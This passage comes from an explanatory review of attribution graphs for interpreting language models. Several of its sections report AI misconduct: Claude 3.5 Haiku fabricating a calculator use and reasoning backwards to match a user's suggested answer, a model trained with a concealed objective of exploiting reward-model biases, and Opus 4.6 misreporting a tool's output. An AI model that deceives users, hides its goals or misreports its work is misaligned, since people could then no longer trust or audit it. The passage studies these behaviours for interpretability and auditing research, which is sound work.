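Researchers can also do the reverse of suppression, keeping the proposed circuit intact and disrupting the rest of the model to test whether the circuit is sufficient. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes the standard approach, which uses a second prompt with the same structure but different relevant information, such as the Dallas prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Dallas". Researchers would run the model on the Chicago prompt but give the circuit's features their activations from the Dallas prompt. If the model still answered "Austin", the circuit would be sufficient to produce that answer in that setting.

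Attribution graphs don't do well on a demanding version of this test. In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the features that contributed most in graphs of Gemma-2 2B, fixed their activations and altered the prompt, for example by adding a neutral opening. They then counted how often the model's output stayed the same.

| Features fixed | Sentiment of sentences | Factual completions |
|---|---|---|
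| Top 3 from the graph | 46.4% | 48.0% |
| Top 5 from the graph | 40.9% | 48.7% |
| Top 10 from the graph | 31.0% | 50.3% |
| Found by a search for sufficiency | 91.9% | 92.6% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that a feature's large contribution does not guarantee that the feature is necessary or sufficient for the output. On the sentiment task, holding more of the graph's top features fixed even made the output less stable.

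The comparison puts the graphs at a disadvantage, because the search looked for the same property that the test measures, and no one claims that the top ten features make up a whole mechanism. The search also set activations to 6.5 times the highest value seen across the altered prompts. A feature that forces an output at that strength may not have caused it at its normal level.

A set of features can also be sufficient without explaining much. On the sentiment task, the search needed only 1.5 features on average. In the Dallas graph, a strongly activated "say Austin" feature might be enough to produce "Austin" on almost any prompt, but that would not explain how the model got from Dallas to its answer. A more useful test would be to fix only the "Texas" and "say a capital" groups at their normal activations, leave attention free, and check whether the original model activates "say Austin"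 on its own.

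## Reading a reason for one answer from a graph

Interventions can confirm that a group of features affected an answer, for example by raising the score of a token. To explain why the model gave that answer, researchers usually make a further claim, such as "the model worked backwards from the user's suggestion" or "the model was pursuing a hidden goal". The evidence for these claims varies a good deal between published cases.

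### A square root and a cosine

Lindsey and colleagues used graphs to check whether Claude 3.5 Haiku's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its final answer, was faithful. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer.

Haiku's reasoning was faithful by this standard on a problem that involved sqrt(0.64). The graph shows the model computing the square root of 64 and basing its answer on the result.

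Haiku can't compute cos(23423) directly. When a problem required it, the model claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The graph contains no sign of a real calculation, so Lindsey and colleagues think the model was guessing. They call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making up an answer without regard for the truth.

In another version of the cosine problem, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and gotten 4. Haiku had to find the cosine and multiply it by 5. It gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product 4. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and for 5 feed into a group labelled "4 / 5 → 0.8", which promotes the digit 8. Haiku had apparently divided the suggested answer by 5 to find a cosine that would produce it. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning.

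Checking the arithmetic would not have exposed this, because cos(23423), with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8.

### Testing the effect of the suggestion

Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each main group of features in the graph for the suggested answer. Each time, the features that depended on the group became less active. The method guarantees some of these effects, as in other patching experiments. Inhibiting a group labelled "say 8" also made an answer beginning with 8 less likely, which is unsurprising. The better evidence is that inhibiting the "4", "5" or "divide by 5" features moved the model's response away from 0.8.

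They also changed the number that the user suggested, which tests the explanation without using the transcoder. On the cosine problem, Haiku consistently produced reasoning that ended at the new suggestion. If the user had suggested 3, for example, Haiku would have needed a cosine of 0.6. On the square root problem, Haiku sometimes second-guessed itself when the suggestion was wrong, but it always computed the square root of 64 as 8 and ended with the correct answer.

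Together, these tests give strong support to the claim that Haiku's answer to the cosine problem depended on the suggestion.

The claim that no calculation took place is much harder to support, like other claims that something is absent. Lindsey and colleagues say they can't rule out computations they can't see.

They also suggest that Haiku might have made an informed guess when it had no suggestion to follow. If an angle is equally likely to point in any direction, its cosine is more often near 1 or −1 than near 0. The probability that the cosine is at least 0.9 in size is

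(2/π) · arccos(0.9) ≈ 29%

while the probability that it is below 0.1 in size is only about 6%. A model that had learned this could favour certain digits without calculating cos(23423). "Guessing" would still be a fair description, but "making up a number at random" would not.

The experiment with different suggestions supports a claim between these two. If Haiku did calculate the cosine somewhere in the network, the result wasn't strong enough to override the user's suggestion. For someone deciding whether to trust the written reasoning, this may matter more than whether Haiku did the calculation at all.

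The graph doesn't show why Haiku attended to the suggestion. The term "motivated reasoning" implies a wish to agree with the user, but the model may have treated the user's handwritten result as evidence, which would be sensible for a calculation it couldn't do. Either way, it would have been wrong to present the number as its own calculation. Researchers could test between these explanations by attributing the 4 to an unreliable source, such as a random number generator. If the model used the suggestion as evidence, it should then rely on it less. Kamath and colleagues' method for tracing attention scores could also help identify the features involved.

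### Whether the cosine case needed a graph

Purely behavioural experiments had already shown that chains of thought could be unfaithful, as Lindsey and colleagues note in the joint review. A typical experiment changes part of a prompt, finds that the answer changes too, and checks whether the written reasoning mentions the part that changed. Varying the user's suggestion is an experiment of this kind, and on its own it would have shown that the answer depended on the suggestion.

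The false claim about the calculator didn't require a graph either. Anyone who knew that Haiku had no calculator could reject it.

The proposed route, in which the model divided 4 by 5 before writing the cosine, came from the graph. The graph was built from a single prompt, so researchers could in principle find a dependence without first guessing which part of the prompt to change. But Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed these prompts with a clear idea of what they might find, and that the problem was somewhat artificial. The case therefore doesn't show how well the method would work for an investigator with no prior suspicions.

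Behavioural methods can also examine individual steps. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how written steps affect later ones and leaves the model's internal mechanisms out of scope. Such a method can show that a written step mattered, but not whether the model carried out the step as written.

### A model trained to please a reward model

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which has learned to imitate human judgements and scores the language model's replies. If the reward model has biases, the language model can learn to exploit them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to do this. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed reward model biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on some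 of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them, so that it would keep its motives secret.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model. In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only on passages about the fictional study or its biases. The researchers then tested the feature on 100 short questions and statements. It was active in all 100 when they formatted these as dialogues between a human and an assistant, but in only one without the formatting, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which relates to one of the biases. Five other features that seemed related were active in 19% to 100% of the dialogues, but in at most 3% of the unformatted versions.

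One of the listed biases favours poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. The model often added such a verse, although nobody had trained it to. Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "And" at the start of one of these verses. In the graph, the format of the dialogue activates the bias features. The bias features and features for poetry together activate features for adding to a text that seems finished, which promote "And now".

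They traced two other replies in the same way. After listing some top law schools, the model urged the user either to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime or to vote. It answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. In each case they inhibited the bias features and checked whether the behaviour changed.

| Behaviour | Trained directly? | Before | With bias features inhibited |
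|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Mentioning 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Encouraging the user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Best ingredient for a soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "vegetables" |

The percentages for the law school reply come from samples of 50, but the changes are too large to be due to chance. These results support the claim that the bias features helped to cause the behaviours.

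The soup example shows how a feature can change an answer without being its main cause. In that graph, the route to "chocolate" through the bias features was weak. Features for herbs and other ingredients promoted "chocolate" more strongly, bypassing the bias features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training had also given the model a direct habit of mentioning chocolate whenever recipes come up. Yet inhibiting the bias features was enough to change the answer. A reader who saw only that experiment could easily conclude that the model had said "chocolate" mainly to please a reward model.

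### From a cause to a goal

Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as "thinking" about the biases whenever it acts as the assistant, and using them when appropriate. This is a stronger claim than that the features affected the model's replies.

If the model aims to please reward models, it should choose whatever it expects them to favour, and change its behaviour when it learns more about them. A model with a collection of habits would behave differently. It might add a verse to poems and mention the police after legal questions without any general aim, but the graphs for those replies could look much the same. The model might also have learned to associate the assistant character with everything on the list. It would then act out a description of how such assistants behave, whether or not this earned a high score.

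The best evidence for a general aim comes from the model's behaviour in many situations. As training continued, the model became more likely to act on biases that it had read about but never practised, such as the one about extra verses. This counts against the idea that it had learned each behaviour separately. It also became more likely to act on new biases that researchers described in the prompt, which is hard to explain as imitation of a fixed list. Another test would be to tell the model that developers had corrected a particular bias. The model should then stop acting on that bias if it was aiming for high scores, but continue if it was acting out of habit.

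The graphs show that the same bias features take part in several quite different behaviours, as we would expect if those behaviours had a common source. Without the behavioural evidence, though, the shared features could represent something less specific, such as a tendency to add unrequested material to a reply.

The labels are also uncertain. Lindsey and colleagues trained the transcoder on the invented documents and other pretraining text, but not on dialogues, so it may have lacked features for the dialogue format and represented that format with features learned for something else. Running the same features on a copy of the model from before the final training would help test this. If they were active in every dialogue there too, their activity would be weak evidence of a goal that the model acquired later. A pure artefact is unlikely, however, because inhibiting the features reduced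 several of the behaviours that their label predicts.

Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams that didn't know its hidden goal, and three worked it out using other methods. According to Anthropic, the teams' techniques included analysing the training data, studying features from sparse autoencoders and testing the model's behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues already knew how the model had been trained when they drew their graphs. Their work explains how a known goal might affect particular replies, but doesn't show that someone could discover an unknown goal from a graph.

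Simple questioning may not be enough to find such a goal. When Anthropic later replicated the model, conversation alone did not expose the new version's objective. The researchers again found a feature related to exploiting the biases of reward models, but they were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team of auditors because they hadn't run another blind test.

### One prompt in four

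These cases come from the roughly a quarter of prompts for which Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying. They chose the cases because the method succeeded on them, and they call the set a biased sample. They write that even in these cases, the mechanisms they describe are only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The researchers tested whether Haiku relied on the suggested 4 in that problem, so this selection doesn't weaken the evidence that it did. But the selection limits what we can conclude about other answers. Graphs are easiest to read when a few recognisable features form short paths, so a collection of readable graphs will make a model's reasoning look simpler than it usually is.

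The one-quarter figure measures how often researchers felt that they had learned something, not how often their explanations were correct. They ran validation experiments only after identifying an interesting case, and they didn't register hypotheses in advance or compare methods blind. We therefore don't know how many convincing explanations would fail if someone tested all of them.

Researchers' expectations can influence how they read a graph, but graphs have also contradicted those expectations. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". They expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break before that line.

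They then suppressed those features and added one for "green", trying each position in turn. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. This is good evidence that Haiku planned this rhyme, because the result depended on a location already identified in the graph. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the relevant features.

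Failures of this kind matter most when someone uses a graph to look for a hidden problem. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers to some type of question secretly depend on a hint, and that a graph reveals the dependence in a quarter of those cases and never raises a false alarm. If the graph of one answer shows no dependence, the probability that the answer relied on a hint falls only from 20% to

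(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 16%

The numbers are invented, but Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about safety audits. They think their method would very likely miss an important computation, so finding no problems would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

### A preschool student who can't do square roots

Later uses of the method have continued to focus on single puzzling replies. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports one such case as a preliminary result. Researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku to act as a preschool student and asked it for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without the instruction, it answered correctly.

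Comparing the two replies is enough to show that the role caused the model to claim ignorance, and the graph adds an account of how. The words "preschool student" activate features for young children and for speaking as a child, which strengthen "I don't know" features. A feature for hard problems also contributes, but it is active too when Haiku plays a graduate student and answers, so difficulty alone can't explain the reply.

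The difficulty feature is inactive for the square root of 25, which the imaginary preschooler gets right. When the researchers activated it on that question, the model became more likely to decline. This is evidence that both the role and the apparent difficulty matter. Comparing prompts with and without the role would not have shown that difficulty matters, although varying the numbers as well might have.

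### Uses in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a report on how the company tested the model, uses attribution graphs to investigate unwanted behaviour. The graphs follow methods from Kamath and colleagues' work on attention and rely on crosscoders, which are related to transcoders and learn features that span several layers. The earlier error rates and test results for transcoders therefore don't apply directly to these graphs.

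In one case, Opus 4.6 ran a program while solving a mathematics problem. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had arranged for the tool to return 492. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active in the transcript, so the researchers wanted to know whether the model had meant to mislead.

The graph shows two competing routes. One leads from the tool's result through a feature for numbers ending in 92. The other starts in the user's message, where the model worked out the answer while reading the problem, and runs through a feature for numbers ending in 91. The second route is stronger, and Anthropic concludes that the model reported 491 because it attended to its earlier calculation, not because of intentional deception.

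The graph is good evidence of where 491 came from, but much weaker evidence of intent. A deliberately misleading reply would also have to get 491 from somewhere, and the model's earlier calculation is the obvious source. The graph explains why the model wrote 491 rather than 492. But the reply was misleading because it presented 491 as the tool's result, when the model could have reported 492 and pointed out the mistake.

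Anthropic's view gets some support from the timing of the deception features, which became active after the model had written 491. We would expect an intention to deceive to be active earlier. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. Its descriptions of the tokens after 491 mention a deceptive response. Anthropic infers that the model recognised the discrepancy only after creating it. But the oracle also described the answer as "subtly wrong", although 491 was mathematically correct, so there is reason for some caution about its descriptions.

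Anthropic's account of the case includes no intervention. A useful experiment would suppress the "ends in 91" feature in the user's message and check whether the model then reported 492. Suppressing any deception features that were even weakly active before the answer would test the other explanation more directly.

The system card also describes "answer thrashing" during training. Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24, but kept writing 48 and finally gave that as its answer. In the attribution graph, the 48 traced back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was reading the problem. Anthropic concludes that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

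Evidence from outside the graph strongly supports this explanation. The training data contained an incorrect answer for the problem, and the model had received higher rewards for writing 48. Someone who knew this could have guessed the explanation without a graph. The graph also shows that the wrong answer was already active before the model began its reasoning, which makes a later arithmetic slip a less likely cause. A simple further test would be to change the lengths in the problem. If the model had memorised 48, it should then be less likely to give that answer.

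Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has a long section on the model's internals. Its headings refer to monitoring activations and to features for "transgressive action", but not to attribution graphs.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning automatically

Examining graphs by hand is too slow for long chains of thought. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, describe a program that compares graphs with written reasoning and produces a score for how unfaithful the reasoning is. It works in four steps:

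1. Select a few important tokens in each sentence. The program ignores tokens that the model was nearly certain to write. It replaces each of the others with an alternative, lets the model finish the sentence again, and measures how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change.
2. Trace a small graph back from the last selected token, using only features at the selected positions as sources.
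3. Convert each sentence's graph into a list of numbers with a neural network. Produce a second list for the same sentence by averaging the model's activations at one layer.
4. Connect the sentences into two larger graphs, one for each kind of list, and measure the distance between them.

Both of the larger graphs use the same rule for the connection from sentence i to a later sentence j:

weight(i→j) = n + λ · max(0, similarity(i, j))

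Here n is 1 if j comes directly after i and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much similarity counts. If λ is 0.5 and two sentences have a similarity of 0.6, the weight is 1.3 for neighbours and 0.3 for sentences further apart. The program then rescales the weights. The final distance depends on the content of the sentences and the connections between them, and a larger distance means the reasoning is more likely to be unfaithful.

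Shen and colleagues report that their program outperforms existing detectors on four datasets. Nobody knows the true mechanism behind each answer, so the labels in those datasets are based on observable signs of unfaithfulness. A high score shows that the program's results match those labels, but it is only indirect evidence that the program has compared the text with what the model actually did.

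The "external" side of the comparison comes from the model's activations while it processes the text, rather than directly from the text, so the program compares two descriptions of the model's internal state. They could differ because the reasoning is unfaithful, or because a graph and an average of activations capture different information about an honest sentence. Training may teach the program to ignore some of these harmless differences, but the cause can't be determined from the score alone.

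Other detectors look for patterns across many graphs. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) checks individual steps of written reasoning, and *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) predicts whether answers based on retrieved documents are faithful. Checking that a reasoning step is correct doesn't establish that it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. When Haiku explained 36 + 59 by carrying the 1, every step was correct, but the graph showed a different method.

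A high score from Shen and colleagues' program is a warning, but it doesn't show whether the model followed a hint, recalled a memorised answer or did something else. The program may also leave out the part of the graph that would show this, because it selects source tokens from the reasoning and not from the user's message. In the cosine problem, the suggested 4 was in the user's message, so a graph built this way would not show the route from the suggestion to 0.8.

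## Comparing graphs traced on different prompts

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but people usually have broader questions about a model. They may ask whether Claude 3.5 Haiku finds every state capital the way it found Austin, or whether it handles a question the same way in French and English. To find out, researchers trace more prompts and look for what the graphs have in common.

### What two graphs share

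Two graphs of the same model, built with the same transcoder, use the same weights and the same dictionary of features, so a given feature has the same encoder and decoder vectors in both. Most of the rest of each graph is specific to its prompt. Each local replacement model takes its attention patterns, normalisation denominators and error vectors from a single run of the original model. Pruning keeps whatever influenced the output of that run, and an analyst groups the features by what mattered on that prompt.

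An edge combines shared and prompt-specific parts. Ameisen and colleagues divide the direct effect of a feature s on a feature t in a way that we can write as

A(s→t) = a_s · (V_st + U_st)

V_st is the part that runs straight along the residual stream, called a virtual weight. Apart from normalisation, it is the same on every prompt. U_st is the part that runs through attention heads, so it depends on where the heads attended. Suppose s has an activation of 2.0 on two prompts and V_st is 0.5. If U_st is 0.3 on one prompt and −0.2 on the other, the edge is 2.0 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.6 on the first and 2.0 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6 on the second, even though s is equally active on both.

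The simplest comparison is to check whether the same numbered feature is active on both prompts. A match doesn't guarantee that the feature plays the same role on both. For example, Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Lindsey and colleagues found that its "4 + 5" features push it to answer "9" here, as they would for a plain sum, but also activate features that use 9 as a step towards the final answer.

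Researchers can also compare supernode labels. This is a looser comparison, because two graphs can each have a "Texas" supernode without sharing any features. Two paths match only if both their labels and the edges between them match. A program can compare statistics, such as the number of nodes, across thousands of graphs without any labels, but two graphs with equal statistics may have nothing else in common.

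Comparing nodes or paths also involves matching positions, because each node is a feature at a particular token. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests how much positions matter in circuits made of larger model components. When two circuits shared an edge, they used it at similar but not identical positions. The match was slightly closer when the circuits came from the same group of inputs.

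### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in their standard prompt and drew a second graph. It had the same structure as the first, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". This similarity is weak evidence by itself, because the same researchers labelled both graphs and had good reason to look for a state between the city and the capital.

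The swap mentioned earlier, which made Haiku answer "Sacramento" on the Dallas prompt, used the California features from this second graph. Its success is much better evidence that the two graphs are comparable, because the features came from a run with different attention patterns and errors, yet had the effect on the Dallas prompt that we would expect from the graphs.

The California features might promote "Sacramento" whatever the question. If so, the swap would reveal little about the step from a state to its capital. One way to check is to make the same swap in a prompt that asks for the state's largest city. If the features represent California as a state, the model should answer "Los Angeles".

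Other swaps also worked, but some needed a stronger injection of the new features, which in those cases represented places that aren't US states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism active on the original prompt. The strength required may therefore be a rough measure of how comparable two graphs are.

Birardi and Paulo made swaps between all 50 states in Gemma-2 2B, taking each state's features from its own graph. For each of the 2,450 swaps, they could change the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination of these. The 72.8% success rate reported earlier depends on choosing the best combination for each swap, and changing all three was best in only 15% of cases. The best combination depended largely on the new state and often worked for many original states.

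Most states worked as the original state, but a few, including Nevada, Maine and Vermont, rarely worked as the new one. Birardi and Paulo think this is probably because the model gives those states' capitals a low probability even without an intervention. If all 50 graphs had the same circuit with interchangeable parts, we would expect the same combination to work for every state. The results suggest that the graphs have a similar overall structure but differ in which group of features has the most effect.

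### The same question in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, one set of features represents the idea of an antonym, another represents smallness, and a third tracks the language. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

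Someone who compared only the pruned graphs would therefore find half as much overlap. The other 10 shared features were active on every prompt, but pruning removed each from at least one graph because it had too little influence there. The languages may really differ in how much these features mattered, but the model represented the concepts on every prompt.

Interventions support the view that the circuits are similar. The researchers replaced the antonym features in each language with synonym features from an English prompt, and Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in that language. They had to set the synonym features to six times their activation on the English prompt, but the strength at which the answer changed was about the same in all three languages. Replacing the size features with temperature features, also from an English prompt, produced the opposite of "hot" in each language.

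The antonym features help turn "small" into "large" by changing where attention heads attend, which none of the three graphs can show. The graphs may therefore agree partly because they all leave out this step.

To look beyond individual prompts, Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. They measured the overlap between two versions by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either. For example, if two versions each activated 400 features and shared 200, the overlap would be 200 / 600, or about 0.33. They compared this overlap with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

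Features in the middle layers were much less tied to one language than features near the beginning or end of the model. Haiku's features overlapped more between languages than a smaller model's did, and the difference was especially large for pairs with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

Anthropic writes in its summary of this research that the overlap suggests "a kind of universal 'language of thought.'" That claim goes further than the measurement, which counts active features but not the connections between them. Lindsey and colleagues also found that English has a special status, in that the multilingual "say large" features often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. The features Haiku shares between languages can therefore still work somewhat differently in each.

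### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

Features can also fail to recur on prompts where we would expect them. No feature appeared on all twelve of the "during" prompts from Ameisen and colleagues, mentioned earlier. Features also became less general as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grew.

An analyst who studies only one of these prompts can avoid the problem by grouping whichever "during" features are active. But comparing all twelve could then mean comparing twelve groups with the same label and different members. We might conclude that Haiku has several ways of arriving at "during" if we go by the numbered features, but only one if we go by the labels. We can't tell from the test which is right, because the narrow features could reflect real differences between contexts or just the way the transcoder divides up a single concept.

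A larger dictionary therefore makes each graph more accurate but can make graphs harder to compare. The test also shows that a missing feature is weak evidence of a different mechanism, because a similar feature may have taken its place.

A shared feature is better evidence of a common step only if unrelated prompts don't share it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks in several models. In the Gemma-2 models, one method gave every pair of tasks an overlap of 0.62 to 1.00. The circuits for Boolean logic and for choosing between two names in a sentence were identical. These circuits consist of whole model components, so we would expect them to overlap more than attribution graphs, which draw on millions of narrow features. Still, two attribution graphs could share many features that only indicate, for example, that the text is in English.

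The paper also uses a test that could be adapted to attribution graphs. It measures the drop in accuracy on a task from removing that task's circuit, then compares this with the average drop from removing the circuits of the other five tasks. If the drops are similar, the circuit isn't specific to its task, even if it appears consistently.

There is some evidence that graphs traced on different prompts share a core of features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces graphs back from linear probes, which are simple classifiers, and compares the graphs for 100 prompts. The graphs differed in their less important features, but the features that best predicted the probe's result appeared more often than random ones. This pattern was strongest for toxicity and sentiment, where a few features for particular words recurred, and weaker for reasoning.

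The paper describes this core as a sign of a common mechanism. But the core features were selected because they predicted the probe's result, and a feature that rarely appeared would have predicted it poorly. This selection probably explains some of the difference between the core features and random ones.

### Weights that apply to every prompt

Virtual weights offer a way to study how features interact without choosing a prompt. For a cross-layer feature s and a later feature t,

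V_st = (the sum of s's decoder vectors for the layers before t reads) · (t's encoder vector)

Ameisen and colleagues found that in Haiku, features for many specific kinds of harm feed into the "harmful request" features. They also found that features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features for saying a number that ends in 5. A graph for one sum would normally show only one of these connections.

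Most virtual weights are much harder to interpret. Millions of features read from and write to the same residual stream, so almost every pair has some connection, even pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call these connections interference. When they listed the strongest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature in the 18-layer model, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

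They tried to correct for this with a measure called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA_st = (E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t]) · V_st

E stands for the average over a large body of text. The fraction is the average activation of the source, giving more weight to places where the target is strongly active. If the two features are never active together, the fraction is zero and the connection disappears. An example with invented numbers shows both the benefit and the problems:

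| Source feature | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the target | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Unrelated, never active with the target | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very active on nearly all text | 0.02 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Always keeps the target inactive | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA removes the unrelated feature, which had the largest virtual weight. But it ranks the third feature highest despite its tiny virtual weight, and it removes the fourth, which has a real effect. Ameisen and colleagues report both problems. For the "say a game name" feature, many more of the top connections made sense after the correction, and a feature for the sport Ultimate frisbee stayed near the top.

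TWERA also leaves out everything that passes through attention heads. It can therefore help show which features tend to work together within a token position, but not how the model combines information from different words.

### Addition over 10,000 prompts

Another way to reduce interference is to study a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues did this with the 10,000 addition prompts they had used to check their labels for Haiku's features. They kept only features active on at least 10 of these prompts and examined the virtual weights between them.

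Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. Features for individual numbers feed into lookup-table features, such as "6 + 9", which feed into features for properties of the sum. This pattern is a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. The researchers published a similar map of 2,931 features for the smaller 18-layer model.

Here, a single graph suggested a mechanism, and a study of the whole task showed that the same kinds of connection exist for other sums. This is probably the best example of going from one graph to a general account. However, the account describes the CLT, so it doesn't establish whether Haiku itself uses lookup tables or a helix.

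At least one of these features has the same role well outside simple sums. The "6 + 9" feature from the graph for 36 + 59 was also active in academic citations, tables of astronomical measurements and a column of costs. In one citation, Haiku had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. Since volume 1 came out in 1960, the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the last digit comes from 9 + 6.

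When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence that the feature plays the same role in different prompts than its activity alone. The experiment doesn't explain how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition, which the researchers leave as an open question.

### Finding the same role without the same feature

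If the features vary between prompts, researchers can look for features that play the same role. ADAG, a grouping method from Arora and colleagues, does this by comparing neurons' causes and effects across a dataset. It averages two neurons' similarity only over the prompts where both appear, so it doesn't count them as different just because one narrowly missed the pruning threshold on some prompts.

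This average can mislead when neurons rarely appear together. A pair that appears together on 2 prompts out of 100 and scores 0.9 on both has the same average as a pair that scores 0.9 on all 100, though the evidence for it is much weaker. A pair that never appears together scores zero, even if both neurons have the same role. This could happen with the narrow "during" features. Such a pair could still end up in one group, but only through their similarity to other neurons.

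In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen define the role before they look for features that fill it. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output that word or concept later, and not merely as the next token.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write text that leads up to the word or concept and makes it fit.

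For example, a model might already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the first condition holds. The second holds only if the representation also helped produce "is", which is unlikely because a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

The main test uses sentences like the earlier one about an accountant, where the right article depends on the planned word. Hanna and Ameisen traced a separate graph for every example in five Qwen-3 models. The planned word changes between examples, so they couldn't look for the same feature in every graph. They counted a feature as planning-related if it was active on the last token of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in 5 of the 10 texts that activated it most. This rule found features similar to those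 they had identified by hand.

When the models correctly chose "an", more of the influence passed through planning features than when they got it wrong. For "a", the difference was smaller and reversed. The researchers then raised the planning features to five times their usual activation on examples the models had failed. Performance improved greatly where "an" was correct but hardly changed where "a" was. Raising random features didn't help.

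An "accountant" feature might also promote "an" directly, without the model working backwards from the planned word. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all the other features fixed. This made the effects much weaker, so much of the original effect must have passed through other features, such as those for saying "a" or "an".

These results are stronger evidence of a common mechanism than any one graph could be, because they combine many examples, a fixed rule and controls. However, the rule requires researchers to know the planned word in advance. The findings also didn't extend to rhyming couplets, where the same models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead, and even the large ones showed no backward planning.

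### Predicting errors from graph statistics

Some researchers compare graphs without interpreting the features. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (October 2025), a team at Meta replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with per-layer transcoders and traced an attribution graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. They then used a classifier to predict from the graph's statistics whether the step was correct.

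They pruned each graph and converted it into a list of numbers, including the number of active features overall and in each layer, the average and maximum influence, how densely the nodes were connected, and the probability of the output token. They then trained a standard classifier on graphs from steps with known errors.

The table shows how well the classifier ranked incorrect steps above correct ones. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. GSM8K is a set of math word problems.

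| Trained on | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

The classifier beat every alternative when the team trained and tested it on the same task, but it transferred poorly between tasks. The version trained on arithmetic scored only 57.0 on GSM8K, although both involve calculation, and the versions trained on GSM8K and Boolean logic did worse than guessing on each other's task. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance, so one classifier can learn several patterns of error. But the results give little reason to think that faulty reasoning in general has a recognisable graph.

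Even with the better scores, the classifier would have to flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K to catch 95% of the errors.

The pattern of connections contributed fairly little, although the team describes the statistics as a "structural fingerprint". Removing the statistics for connections and paths lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing those for the nodes' influence and activation lowered it to 88.3. The classifier may also be detecting difficulty, since harder steps could produce both different graphs and more errors. Problem length is an unlikely explanation, because the classifier kept its advantage on problems with 5, 7 and 10 operators, but steps within one problem can also differ in difficulty.

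The statistics can direct a researcher to a more specific cause. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the team set this feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer, 147. The statistics only indicated where to look, and the team found the explanation by interpreting the feature and changing it.

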